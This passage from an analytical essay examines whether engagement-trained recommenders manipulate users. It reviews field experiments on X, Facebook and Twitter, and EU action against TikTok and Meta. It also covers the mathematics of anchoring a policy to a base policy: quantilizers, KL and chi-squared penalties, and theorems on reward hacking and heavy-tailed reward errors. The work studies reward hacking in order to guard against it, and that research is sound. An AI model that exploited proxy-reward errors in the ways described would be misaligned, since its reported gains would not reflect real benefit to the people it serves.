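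The algorithm clearly meets the first condition of the definition, because it changed what people believed and whom they followed. The second is doubtful. The algorithm raised engagement, but nothing in the data indicates that it did so by making people more conservative. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift was a by-product of X promoting posts that attracted attention, which in that place and year happened to be more conservative. In the same piece, the philosopher Belén Laspra says that the work "does not demonstrate massive manipulation". As for the third condition, the researchers did not ask participants whether they approved of the change.

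Gauthier and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. If Elon Musk's preferences influenced the ranking, the shift would be weak evidence about engagement optimization. Some older evidence favors the by-product explanation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a trial in which Twitter staff and outside academics put about two million users on a chronological feed. They found that the algorithm favored right-leaning politicians and news sources, and Gauthier and colleagues note that this was well before Musk bought the company. An engagement algorithm can therefore lean to one side even if its owner doesn't want it to, but this does not rule out an owner's influence in 2023.

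A recommender that learns from users' choices learns from people whom an earlier recommender has already influenced. On X, those choices included new follows, which then determined what people saw even without the algorithm. Collecting new logs would therefore not recover the preferences users had before that influence.

### The null results at Meta

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier and better-known experiment in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

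The content of the feeds did change, but not uniformly for the better. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Compared with time order, Facebook's ranking was therefore increasing uncivil content and reducing the share from untrustworthy sources. An engagement-tuned policy isn't necessarily worse than its baseline in every respect, particularly when the company has built other goals into the ranking.

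A companion experiment also found no effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users did not detectably change any of eight attitude measures.

The results from X suggest one way to reconcile these findings. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and on X switching it off had no effect on attitudes either. An algorithmic feed may change political attitudes early, by leading people to follow accounts that they keep following, in which case a later switch to a chronological feed would not reverse the change. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the trial may also have differed from the majority in ways that made them react more strongly to the algorithm. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained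 after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

The Meta trial had other limits. Three months may be too short to undo years of use, and participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected what those friends saw and passed on. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Even so, the null results are evidence against any claim that engagement ranking strongly and continuously influences users' political attitudes. They are weaker evidence against premise 4, because a policy can manipulate people into watching longer without changing their politics, and the trial did find a large effect on time spent.

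### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues come closest to measuring endorsement. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets each person's engagement-based feed would have shown, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Comparing the two feeds separates the effect of the algorithm's selection from that of the user's choice of whom to follow.

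Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (0.75 for political tweets alone), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27, and thought worse of their opponents, by 0.17.

Users liked the engagement-based feed slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm increased time on the platform. So, at least for politics, the algorithm was raising engagement with tweets that users said they valued less.

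The audit is good evidence of a gap between engagement and endorsement, and it makes the manipulative version of the outrage-heavy feed more plausible, but it does not fully establish that version. Participants reported whether they wanted similar tweets, and a person can find a tweet worthless without having been influenced by it. The measured influence was anger reported straight after reading, which may not have lasted, and the audit did not test whether that anger caused the engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

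The audit may understate the algorithm's effect. Over the years, users had followed accounts that the algorithm recommended, and authors may have learned to write what it rewarded. Both would make the chronological feed more like the engagement-based one, and the measured difference smaller.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based feed, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common in both feeds. People can endorse one-sided content, so a policy could stop manipulating its users and still show them a flattering view of politics.

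### Changing the ranking while people use it

Researchers can also learn what engagement ranking does by replacing it. In the largest such trial, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. They assigned 9,386 US users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts, either with posts likely to appeal to both parties or with posts that contradicted party stereotypes. The fifth added news from credible sources.

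Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the US over the long term. The ranking that added news and the one that demoted outrage reduced hostility the most, by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. Measures of well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change significantly.

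The effect may be small partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people use them most. Changing the feed for everyone might also alter what creators post, though nobody has tested that here.

The trial cannot establish that the normal rankings had been making people more hostile, because the alternatives were designed to reduce hostility and may have lowered it below the level people would have had with no ranking at all. The trial deliberately influenced participants through their feeds, and they did not know which ranking they had. This was not manipulation as defined here, because the purpose was not to gain engagement and participants had agreed to take part in a study.

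The alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but, more surprisingly, increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized active use, no replacement could have increased it. A company's wish to maximize engagement is therefore weak evidence that its feed contains every manipulative trick that would work. Training finds only some of them, and the company may have other goals too.

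### The missing evidence on short video

Kuaishou's users watch short videos, but the experiments on users come from X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where people mostly read posts and researchers mostly studied politics. Applying their results to Kuaishou assumes that short-video ranking influences people in at least a comparable way. The influence might be stronger, since the next video plays without a click, or it might appear in sleep and mood instead of political views.

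European regulators have made accusations about short video specifically. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), a February press release, says that TikTok's constant supply of new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". In November, the Commission added a preliminary finding about the recommender itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission objects that interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of them. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).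 TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and the Commission has not yet made a final decision.

The Commission's view deserves some weight because it had access to TikTok's internal documents, which outside researchers lack. But a recommender also shows people more of what they watched when it learns an ordinary interest, such as cooking. To show manipulation, the Commission would need evidence that the repetition changed users in a way that kept them watching, and that they would have refused that change.

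### The reply that engagement reflects real preferences

A defender of engagement ranking can find support in most of these experiments. Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets a little higher overall. Meta's users spent much less time with chronological feeds, and some turned to TikTok and YouTube instead. Users of the five alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. On X, the algorithm had no significant effect on well-being. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* also notes that audits using automated accounts are commonly criticized because an algorithm may only be reflecting preferences it has learned from users.

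Companies reason the same way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment at Netflix, starts from a model in which more relevant recommendations lead people to watch more. To test whether recommendations account for the extra viewing, it looks only at the first thing people play in each session, which excludes episodes that follow on automatically. This is a sensible precaution, because starting something is a more deliberate choice than letting the next episode play.

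This reply is probably right about most of what people see. But satisfied and manipulated users can both produce higher engagement, so we can't tell them apart by viewing time. Some of the supporting evidence is also ambiguous. People who leave a chronological feed for TikTok may miss content they valued, or they may be looking for something equally hard to stop using. The alternative rankings that gave users worse experiences were mainly those that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the rankings needed more testing with users.

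Premise 4 is also compatible with a feed that mostly serves people well. If 95% of a feed is welcome, users will rate it highly on average, and the remaining 5% can still grow whenever the reward favors it. The Twitter audit found a similar pattern, in which the feed was slightly better overall but its political tweets were worse.

The argument about anchoring can start from a weaker premise, that engagement training gave some items a larger share of the feed than users would choose, even if those items changed no one. The mathematics applies to any group of items that engagement favors, and the audit supports the premise for political tweets on Twitter in early 2023. This premise also supports a weaker conclusion, that anchoring to that feed would make the product worse by preserving tweets people would rather not see. It would not follow that the new recommender had inherited a way of controlling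 users.

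## What safety guarantees are worth when the base policy is unsafe

A platform might cite theorems about policies that stay close to an older policy as evidence that anchoring is safe. These theorems compare a new policy with its base policy, the literature's term for the reference policy. A policy is relatively safe if it does no more harm than its base, or at most a known multiple of that harm. It is absolutely safe if its harm stays below an acceptable level, whatever the base did. A new feed with 29% manipulative items is relatively safe if the old feed had 30%, but both feeds may still be unacceptable. To get from relative to absolute safety, someone has to show separately that the base is safe.

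### Quantilizers

The simplest guarantee concerns quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, and picks at random from what is left (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the best tenth of what the base policy would do. With $q = 1$, it copies the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

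Because the quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the rest, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $D$ is the base distribution, $Q$ the quantilizer's distribution and $h(a) \ge 0$ the harm from action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h].$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$. If the base policy does harm 1% of the time, the quantilizer does harm at most 10% of the time. If the base policy does harm 20% of the time, the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing. Raising $q$ to 1 only lowers the bound to 20%, the base policy's own rate of harm.

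The harm reaches the bound when the harmful actions also have the highest reward. In the invented feed, 5% of recommendations were outrage clips, which got two minutes of viewing while everything else got one. The top tenth of that feed contains every outrage clip, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ shows outrage half the time, the most the bound allows. If 40% of the old feed's recommendations had been outrage clips, the quantilizer would show only outrage clips.

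A KL penalty gives a similar guarantee when rewards are bounded. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, the exponential formula ensures that no item is more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. When $R$ is 2.3 times $\beta$, this factor is about ten, so the guarantee is about the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and stops limiting the risk at about the same base rates.

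Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same cap on how much likelier any action can become than under the base policy. A more sophisticated algorithm therefore can't improve the guarantee without a better base policy or a further assumption.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides performance into an explicit reward, which the designer writes down, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. The guarantee assumes that the implicit reward averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations that make up the base distribution. The reasoning is that a good teacher may forget to state a requirement but will still demonstrate it. According to *When to use quantilization*, teachers should not leave out of the reward "the same mistakes that they themselves frequently make".

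For a recommender trained on logs, the base policy is the previous recommender. An engagement reward leaves out whether users endorse the way the system influences them, so the previous recommender may have influenced users in ways they don't endorse many times a day. If so, the guarantee still holds, but only with a large $k$, where $k$ is the bound on the base policy's expected loss. The quantilizer's bound is $k/q$, which is then also large.

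A base that is good on average may not be enough either. Suppose that nine-tenths of the old recommendations benefited users by one unit that the reward did not measure, while the other tenth harmed them by nine units. The implicit reward averages zero, so $k = 0$. If the harmful tenth is also the most engaging, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ shows only that tenth and harms users by nine units per recommendation. Carey's version of Taylor's theorem accounts for this by adding a term that depends on the largest possible hidden benefit. Carey also proves that if hidden benefits and losses have no limit, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

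Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using people's play as the base policy. In all three, the quantilizers had better true performance than systems trained to maximize a faulty reward. But they clearly improved on plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. Most of the protection seems to have come from the human demonstrations, and a log of an engagement-optimized feed does not offer equivalent protection.

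Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further, as MIRI acknowledges. If each pick can become ten times as likely, a particular sequence of three picks can become a thousand times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems, but it still assumes a limit on the expected cost under the reference distribution.

### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

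Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more informative guarantee, which uses the relationship between the proxy and the true value. They start with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

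The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the policy is in that situation and takes that action, and 0 otherwise.

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a proxy $r$ yields less true value $v$ than the base policy does. The definition also requires $r$ to have a positive correlation $\rho$ with $v$ over the base policy's occupancy measure.

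Under this definition, a reward that had nothing to do with the goal from the start doesn't count as a proxy, and the threshold for failure is clear. But that threshold depends on the base policy. If 30% of the old feed was manipulative and 30% of the new one is too, with everything else equal, the new policy has not hacked its reward. A policy that raises the share from 5% to 6% has hacked it, although its users are much better off than those of the first platform. A company that reports "no reward hacking" in this sense is reporting only that optimization didn't make matters worse, not how much harm remains.

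The main theorem bounds the change in true value. Let $\Delta_v$ be the new policy's average true value minus the base's, in units of the standard deviation of true value under the base, and let $\Delta_r$ be the same for the proxy. If the new policy never does anything that the base never does, then

$$\Delta_v \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_r - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum \frac{(P-Q)^2}{Q}.$$

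The first term in the large brackets is the gain in the proxy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, and it shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty, the true value must have risen.

The proof separates the proxy into a part that tracks true value and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. A new policy can favor actions with a high remainder, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can raise the average remainder to at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the part that tracks true value.

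In the invented feed, the candidate policy raised the share of outrage clips eightfold, from 5% to 40%, which gives $\chi^2 = 2.59$ and a proxy gain of 1.61 standard deviations. If viewing time and benefit have a correlation of 0.5 in the old feed, the theorem guarantees that this change benefits users by at least 0.43 standard deviations. That guarantee depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation is zero or negative, the theorem guarantees nothing.

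The theorem gives absolute safety only when the base policy's true value is already close to that of the best possible policy. In that case, a corollary shows that the new policy is also close to the best, with an adjustment for the bound on its improvement. Someone therefore still has to establish that the base policy is good.

Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that the bound can never be positive if the base policy is already the best possible one for the proxy. No other policy can then have a positive $\Delta_r$, so the right-hand side is at most zero, which the base itself attains. A recommender retrained on the same engagement reward that shaped its predecessor is close to this situation. The theorem can guarantee that keeping the base policy is no worse than the base, but it can't guarantee an improvement. If the platform changes the reward, $\Delta_r$ can be positive again, and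 the theorem becomes useful if the new reward correlates with benefit in the old feed.

### Why they compare occupancy measures

The usual RLHF penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss large changes in which situations arise. In their example from a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on differences in individual actions can guarantee a lower bound on true value.

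A feed could drift in a similar way. Slightly more conservative posts each day might lead a user to follow more conservative accounts, as happened in the experiment on X, and those follows then change what the user sees afterwards. A penalty on each day's choices wouldn't capture this, because it takes the user's new situation as given. An occupancy penalty would, but only for situations the platform can observe. The platform can compare lists of followed accounts, but its logs don't directly record mood or preferences.

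The argument for chi-squared over KL is that it penalizes behavior that was rare under the base policy much more heavily. Under reverse KL, the penalty for raising some kind of content from a 0.1% share to 30% is about four times the penalty for removing content with a 30% share. Under chi-squared, the penalties are 89.5 and 0.43, a ratio of roughly 200. This helps guard against new forms of manipulation and keeps the penalty for removing old ones relatively small. But it also heavily penalizes bringing back good content that the old system had stopped showing.

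Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy ignores political costs. The diabetes proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the chat test, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the gridworld, a toy problem, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

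| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Each of the chat model's responses stands alone, so the action-level and occupancy penalties are the same for it, and that row only compares KL with chi-squared. Training without a penalty was worse than the base everywhere. The action-level penalty prevented the collapse but hardly improved on the base in the pandemic and diabetes simulators, while the occupancy penalty improved on the base in both.

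These are good results for anchoring to a suitable base policy. In traffic, the base came from a standard model of human driving that was not trained to maximize average speed. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the base has already been optimized for the proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) identify some practical weaknesses in Laidlaw and colleagues' work in their follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer can't do when the true reward is unknown. They also undertrained the network that estimates occupancy, so in some environments the policy still reached situations the base policy never visited.

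Liu and colleagues replace the single proxy with a worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the new policy to do well under the least favorable one. In the notation used here, their guarantee is

$$\Delta_v \;\ge\; \rho\,\Delta_r - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) - \Delta_r^2}.$$

In the invented feed, this raises the guaranteed benefit from 0.43 to 0.72 standard deviations. The bound still measures only improvement over the base, and it is still at most zero when the base is already the best policy for the proxy. It also requires a value for $\rho$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to select one. They tried several values and kept whichever gave the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the diabetes simulator.

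### How past optimization weakens the correlation

Past optimization can reduce the correlation that both theorems depend on. *Another view of quantilizers* describes the general problem that a metric often stops tracking a goal at the metric's extreme values. A paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number probably doesn't serve the owner well.

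Even without any such breakdown at the extremes, selection alone weakens a correlation. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any feed. Suppose that engagement and value follow a joint normal distribution over all items in a catalogue, with a correlation of 0.5. The old recommender shows only the top 5% by engagement. Within that group, the variance of engagement is just 13.8% of what it was, because all the low-engagement items are gone. If $u^2$ is the fraction of variance that remains, the new correlation is

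$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.372}{\sqrt{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.138}} \approx 0.21.$$

Statisticians call this range restriction. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it predicts less about performance among professionals, who are nearly all tall. When the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.21, the guarantee from Liu and colleagues for the invented feed falls from 0.72 to 0.24 standard deviations. A platform that measured the correlation over its whole catalogue and applied it to its feed would therefore overstate the guarantee.

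In the illustration, the items the old feed selects have an average value about one standard deviation above the catalogue's, so optimizing for engagement served users well. But the easy gains have already been made, and further differences in engagement are less informative about value.

The size of the effect also depends on how accurately the old recommender predicted engagement, because it selected on those predictions. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual engagement and carry no information about value beyond what engagement itself provides. Picking the top 5% by prediction then lowers the correlation between engagement and value only from 0.5 to 0.46. Range restriction is therefore a serious problem only when the recommender predicts engagement accurately.

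In this normal model, the correlation weakens but never becomes negative. It could become negative in a real feed if the most engaging items hold attention by manipulation while slightly less engaging ones hold it by being good. The engagement reward would then no longer meet the definition of a proxy, and the theorems would not apply. A platform could check for this by asking users to rate a sample of what they saw, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, and comparing the ratings with engagement.

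### Guaranteed improvement in the logged reward

Chidambaram and colleagues prove a guarantee for recommenders specifically. Their method, reward-weighted imitation, aims at the logging policy reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the rewards in the log are accurate, the resulting policy has at least as high an average reward as the logging policy for every user history. The reason is simple:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{log}}}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\,e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]} \;\ge\; 0,$$

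where the covariance and the expectation on the right are under the logging policy. The weight rises with the reward, so the two can't have a negative covariance.

Chidambaram and colleagues call the average reward the policy's "value", but the reward is whatever the platform logged. If that was watch time, the theorem guarantees only that watch time doesn't fall, and a policy that recommends a larger share of manipulative items could count as an improvement.

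Logged rewards are also noisy, since someone might rate the same film differently on another day. A second theorem allows for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls short of the logging policy's by no more than

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of items. Chidambaram and colleagues stress that the bound grows only with the logarithm of the catalogue's size, and say that it therefore remains informative for large catalogues. But it starts out large. For their smallest dataset, with 3,706 films, noise of one star and 95% confidence, the possible loss is 9.8 stars, on a scale that runs from one to five. The noise would have to be about a tenth of a star to bring the bound down to one star.

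A third theorem shows that a large enough $\lambda$ limits the loss. With the same noise and a maximum reward of five, guaranteeing a loss of at most half a star requires a $\lambda$ of about 100, far above the values that worked best in the experiments. At that setting, a five-star rating gets only 4% more weight than a one-star rating, so the new policy is almost a copy of the log. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be very loose and recommend tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data instead. This is sensible, but the practical evidence for the method then comes from test scores, which also depend on logged ratings.

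### Heavy-tailed errors defeat closeness in KL

The guarantees discussed so far lose their value when the base policy is bad. A KL limit can also fail when the base policy is good, if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

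The construction slightly raises the probability of extremely overrated outputs. Suppose the reward overstates the true value by more than $t$ units with probability $1/t^3$. Under the base policy, an error above 1,000 units occurs once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises average reward by about 15 units while staying 0.15 nats from the base. If it instead produces errors above a million units once in 100,000 outputs, it gains the same 15 units at a distance of only 0.0003 nats. Users gain nothing in either case, because the extra reward is all error.

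Kwa and colleagues show that in the limit the true value is no higher than under the base policy, even though the reward rises greatly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result without assuming a KL penalty: whether optimizing a measure backfires depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

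The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on true value. In a recommender, they almost certainly would if manipulation both raises watch time and lowers the benefit to the user.

The chi-squared divergence works better than the KL divergence in this example. As the KL divergence shrinks from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, the chi-squared divergence grows from about 100,000 to 100 million. If the reward has finite variance under the base policy, its average can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under that policy, so limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise.

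It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chat, mostly by scoring thousands of random or generated texts, and found that the rewards looked broadly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base policy and barely raised the average reward. Training might also never find the policies in the proof, since they are only some of the policies that score well.

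A recommender's reward may be more exposed to this failure if it uses raw counts of views or likes, because a few viral posts can account for much of the total. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward, such as OneRec-V2's scores of +1, 0 and −1, prevents the failure. The cap is a drawback when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system with capped rewards may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one, and a recommender whose worst score is −1 is penalized no more for a video that does someone lasting harm than for one they disliked.

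## Candidate reference distributions and their defects

Capping the reward removes one source of error, but the guarantees still depend on a good base policy. A platform that stops regularizing toward its logged policy needs another reference distribution, and four tests help compare the candidates.

1. Independence: nobody selected the reference for scoring well on the engagement measure that training now raises.
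2. Low harm: a policy that copied the reference exactly would do users little harm.
3. Usefulness: the reference gives enough probability to items that would benefit the user, so training can reach a good policy without a huge penalty.
4. Availability: the platform has the data to estimate the reference for each user, or can get them.

An ordinary engagement log easily passes the last two tests, which is why developers use it. It fails the first, and the field experiments don't settle whether it passes the second. Whether a reference passes the fourth test depends on the kind of anchoring. An explicit KL penalty needs a reference probability for anything the new policy might show, whereas an imitation loss needs only examples. A platform could therefore use an imitation loss with a few thousand hand-picked videos, although this loss minimizes forward KL, which does little to keep out new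 forms of manipulation.

### Followed accounts in time order

The simplest candidate is a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. A developer can turn it into a distribution by giving equal probability to every recent post from those accounts. The follow list and the posting times determine the reference exactly, so nobody has to fit a model.

Many platforms must already build something like this for users in the EU. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommender "which is not based on profiling". Profiling means, roughly, automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behavior. The article doesn't require the option to use time order or followed accounts. A list of the country's most-watched videos would seem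 to meet the requirement, since everyone would get the same list, but the list would completely fail the independence test.

A Dutch case has settled some of the practical details for the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. On October 2, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had to preserve a user's choice when the user reopened the app or moved to another section (Golunova, 2025). *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta changed its apps in January 2026, but about 4% of users still had the old interface until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then, most Dutch users could choose a chronological feed of followed accounts, while users elsewhere in the EU were still waiting for that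 option, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026).

The wider legal position is unsettled. Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May, and as of July the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3), which concerns how easily users can switch between options. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) describes months of using Meta's apps to check whether the company was obeying the court. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), submitted to the Belgian regulator in March, alleges that YouTube violates the same articles.

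The Commission's draft KIDS Act, from September 2026, treats followed accounts as the less risky source of content. It would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms with certain risky features. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (Dreyer) lists profiling-based recommenders among those features, along with recommendations from beyond a user's own subscriptions. The draft's design rules for recommenders would apply by default unless the provider had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). If the draft becomes law, platforms may end up running a restricted recommender for many adults too, and its logs could supply reference data that platforms don't have today.

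These rules make the alternative feed easier to obtain, but none requires a platform to train its main recommender toward it. Data on how people respond to that feed would be less representative, because the people who switch to it are probably unusual. Fabbri leaves open whether most users would use more control if they had it.

The chronological feed has three defects as a reference. One is that it rewards frequent posting. If a user follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one posts 50 times, the busy account fills a third of the feed. A developer can correct this by picking an account at random and then one of its posts, which reduces the busy account's share to 1%.

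The second defect is harder to correct, because past recommendations influenced the follow list, as the experiment on X showed. Suppose a fifth of a user's follows came from recommendations, and 40% of the posts from those accounts are manipulative, compared with 5% from the other accounts. If all the accounts post equally often, 12% of the posts in the chronological feed are manipulative. A platform that records how each follow began could leave out those that came from recommendations, but it would still miss indirect influence, such as an account the user discovered because a friend's algorithmic feed had promoted it.

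The third defect is that accounts the user doesn't follow have zero probability. Under a reverse KL penalty, the new policy could never recommend them, which would defeat the purpose of most short-video apps. A new user who follows nobody has no reference distribution. The feed also isn't reliably low in harm, since ordering posts by time on Facebook increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources.

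### Random exposure

A policy that picks uniformly from the catalogue is fully independent of engagement, and nobody has to estimate it. Its weakness shows up as soon as one writes out the penalty. With $N$ items in the catalogue,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \log N - H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the new policy's entropy. The penalty therefore depends only on how concentrated the new policy is. A feed of 50 manipulative videos incurs the same penalty as a feed of 50 excellent ones.

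Random exposure also fails the usefulness test. Suppose that 50 items in a catalogue of 10,000 suit a particular user. The uniform reference gives them a 0.5% share, and raising that to 90% requires a reward advantage of 7.5 times $\beta$. To get a usable feed, the developer has to set $\beta$ so low that errors in the reward also have large effects. If the reward mistakenly scores a manipulative item above a useful one by a third of that advantage, the manipulative item becomes 12 times as likely to be recommended.

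A better use of randomness is to show random items in a small part of the traffic and build the reference from what users choose there. The distribution of logged choices was the product of exposure and response, $e(y \mid x)\,c(y \mid x)$. Uniform exposure makes $e$ constant, so only the response remains. If manipulative items make up 5% of the catalogue and users respond to them twice as often as to other items, they get 9.5% of the choices. With the same response rates, they got 46% when they made up 30% of the old system's exposure. This reference no longer depends on the old recommender, but it still depends on engagement because it is built from clicks. Asking users whether they were glad to have seen the item would remove much of that dependence.

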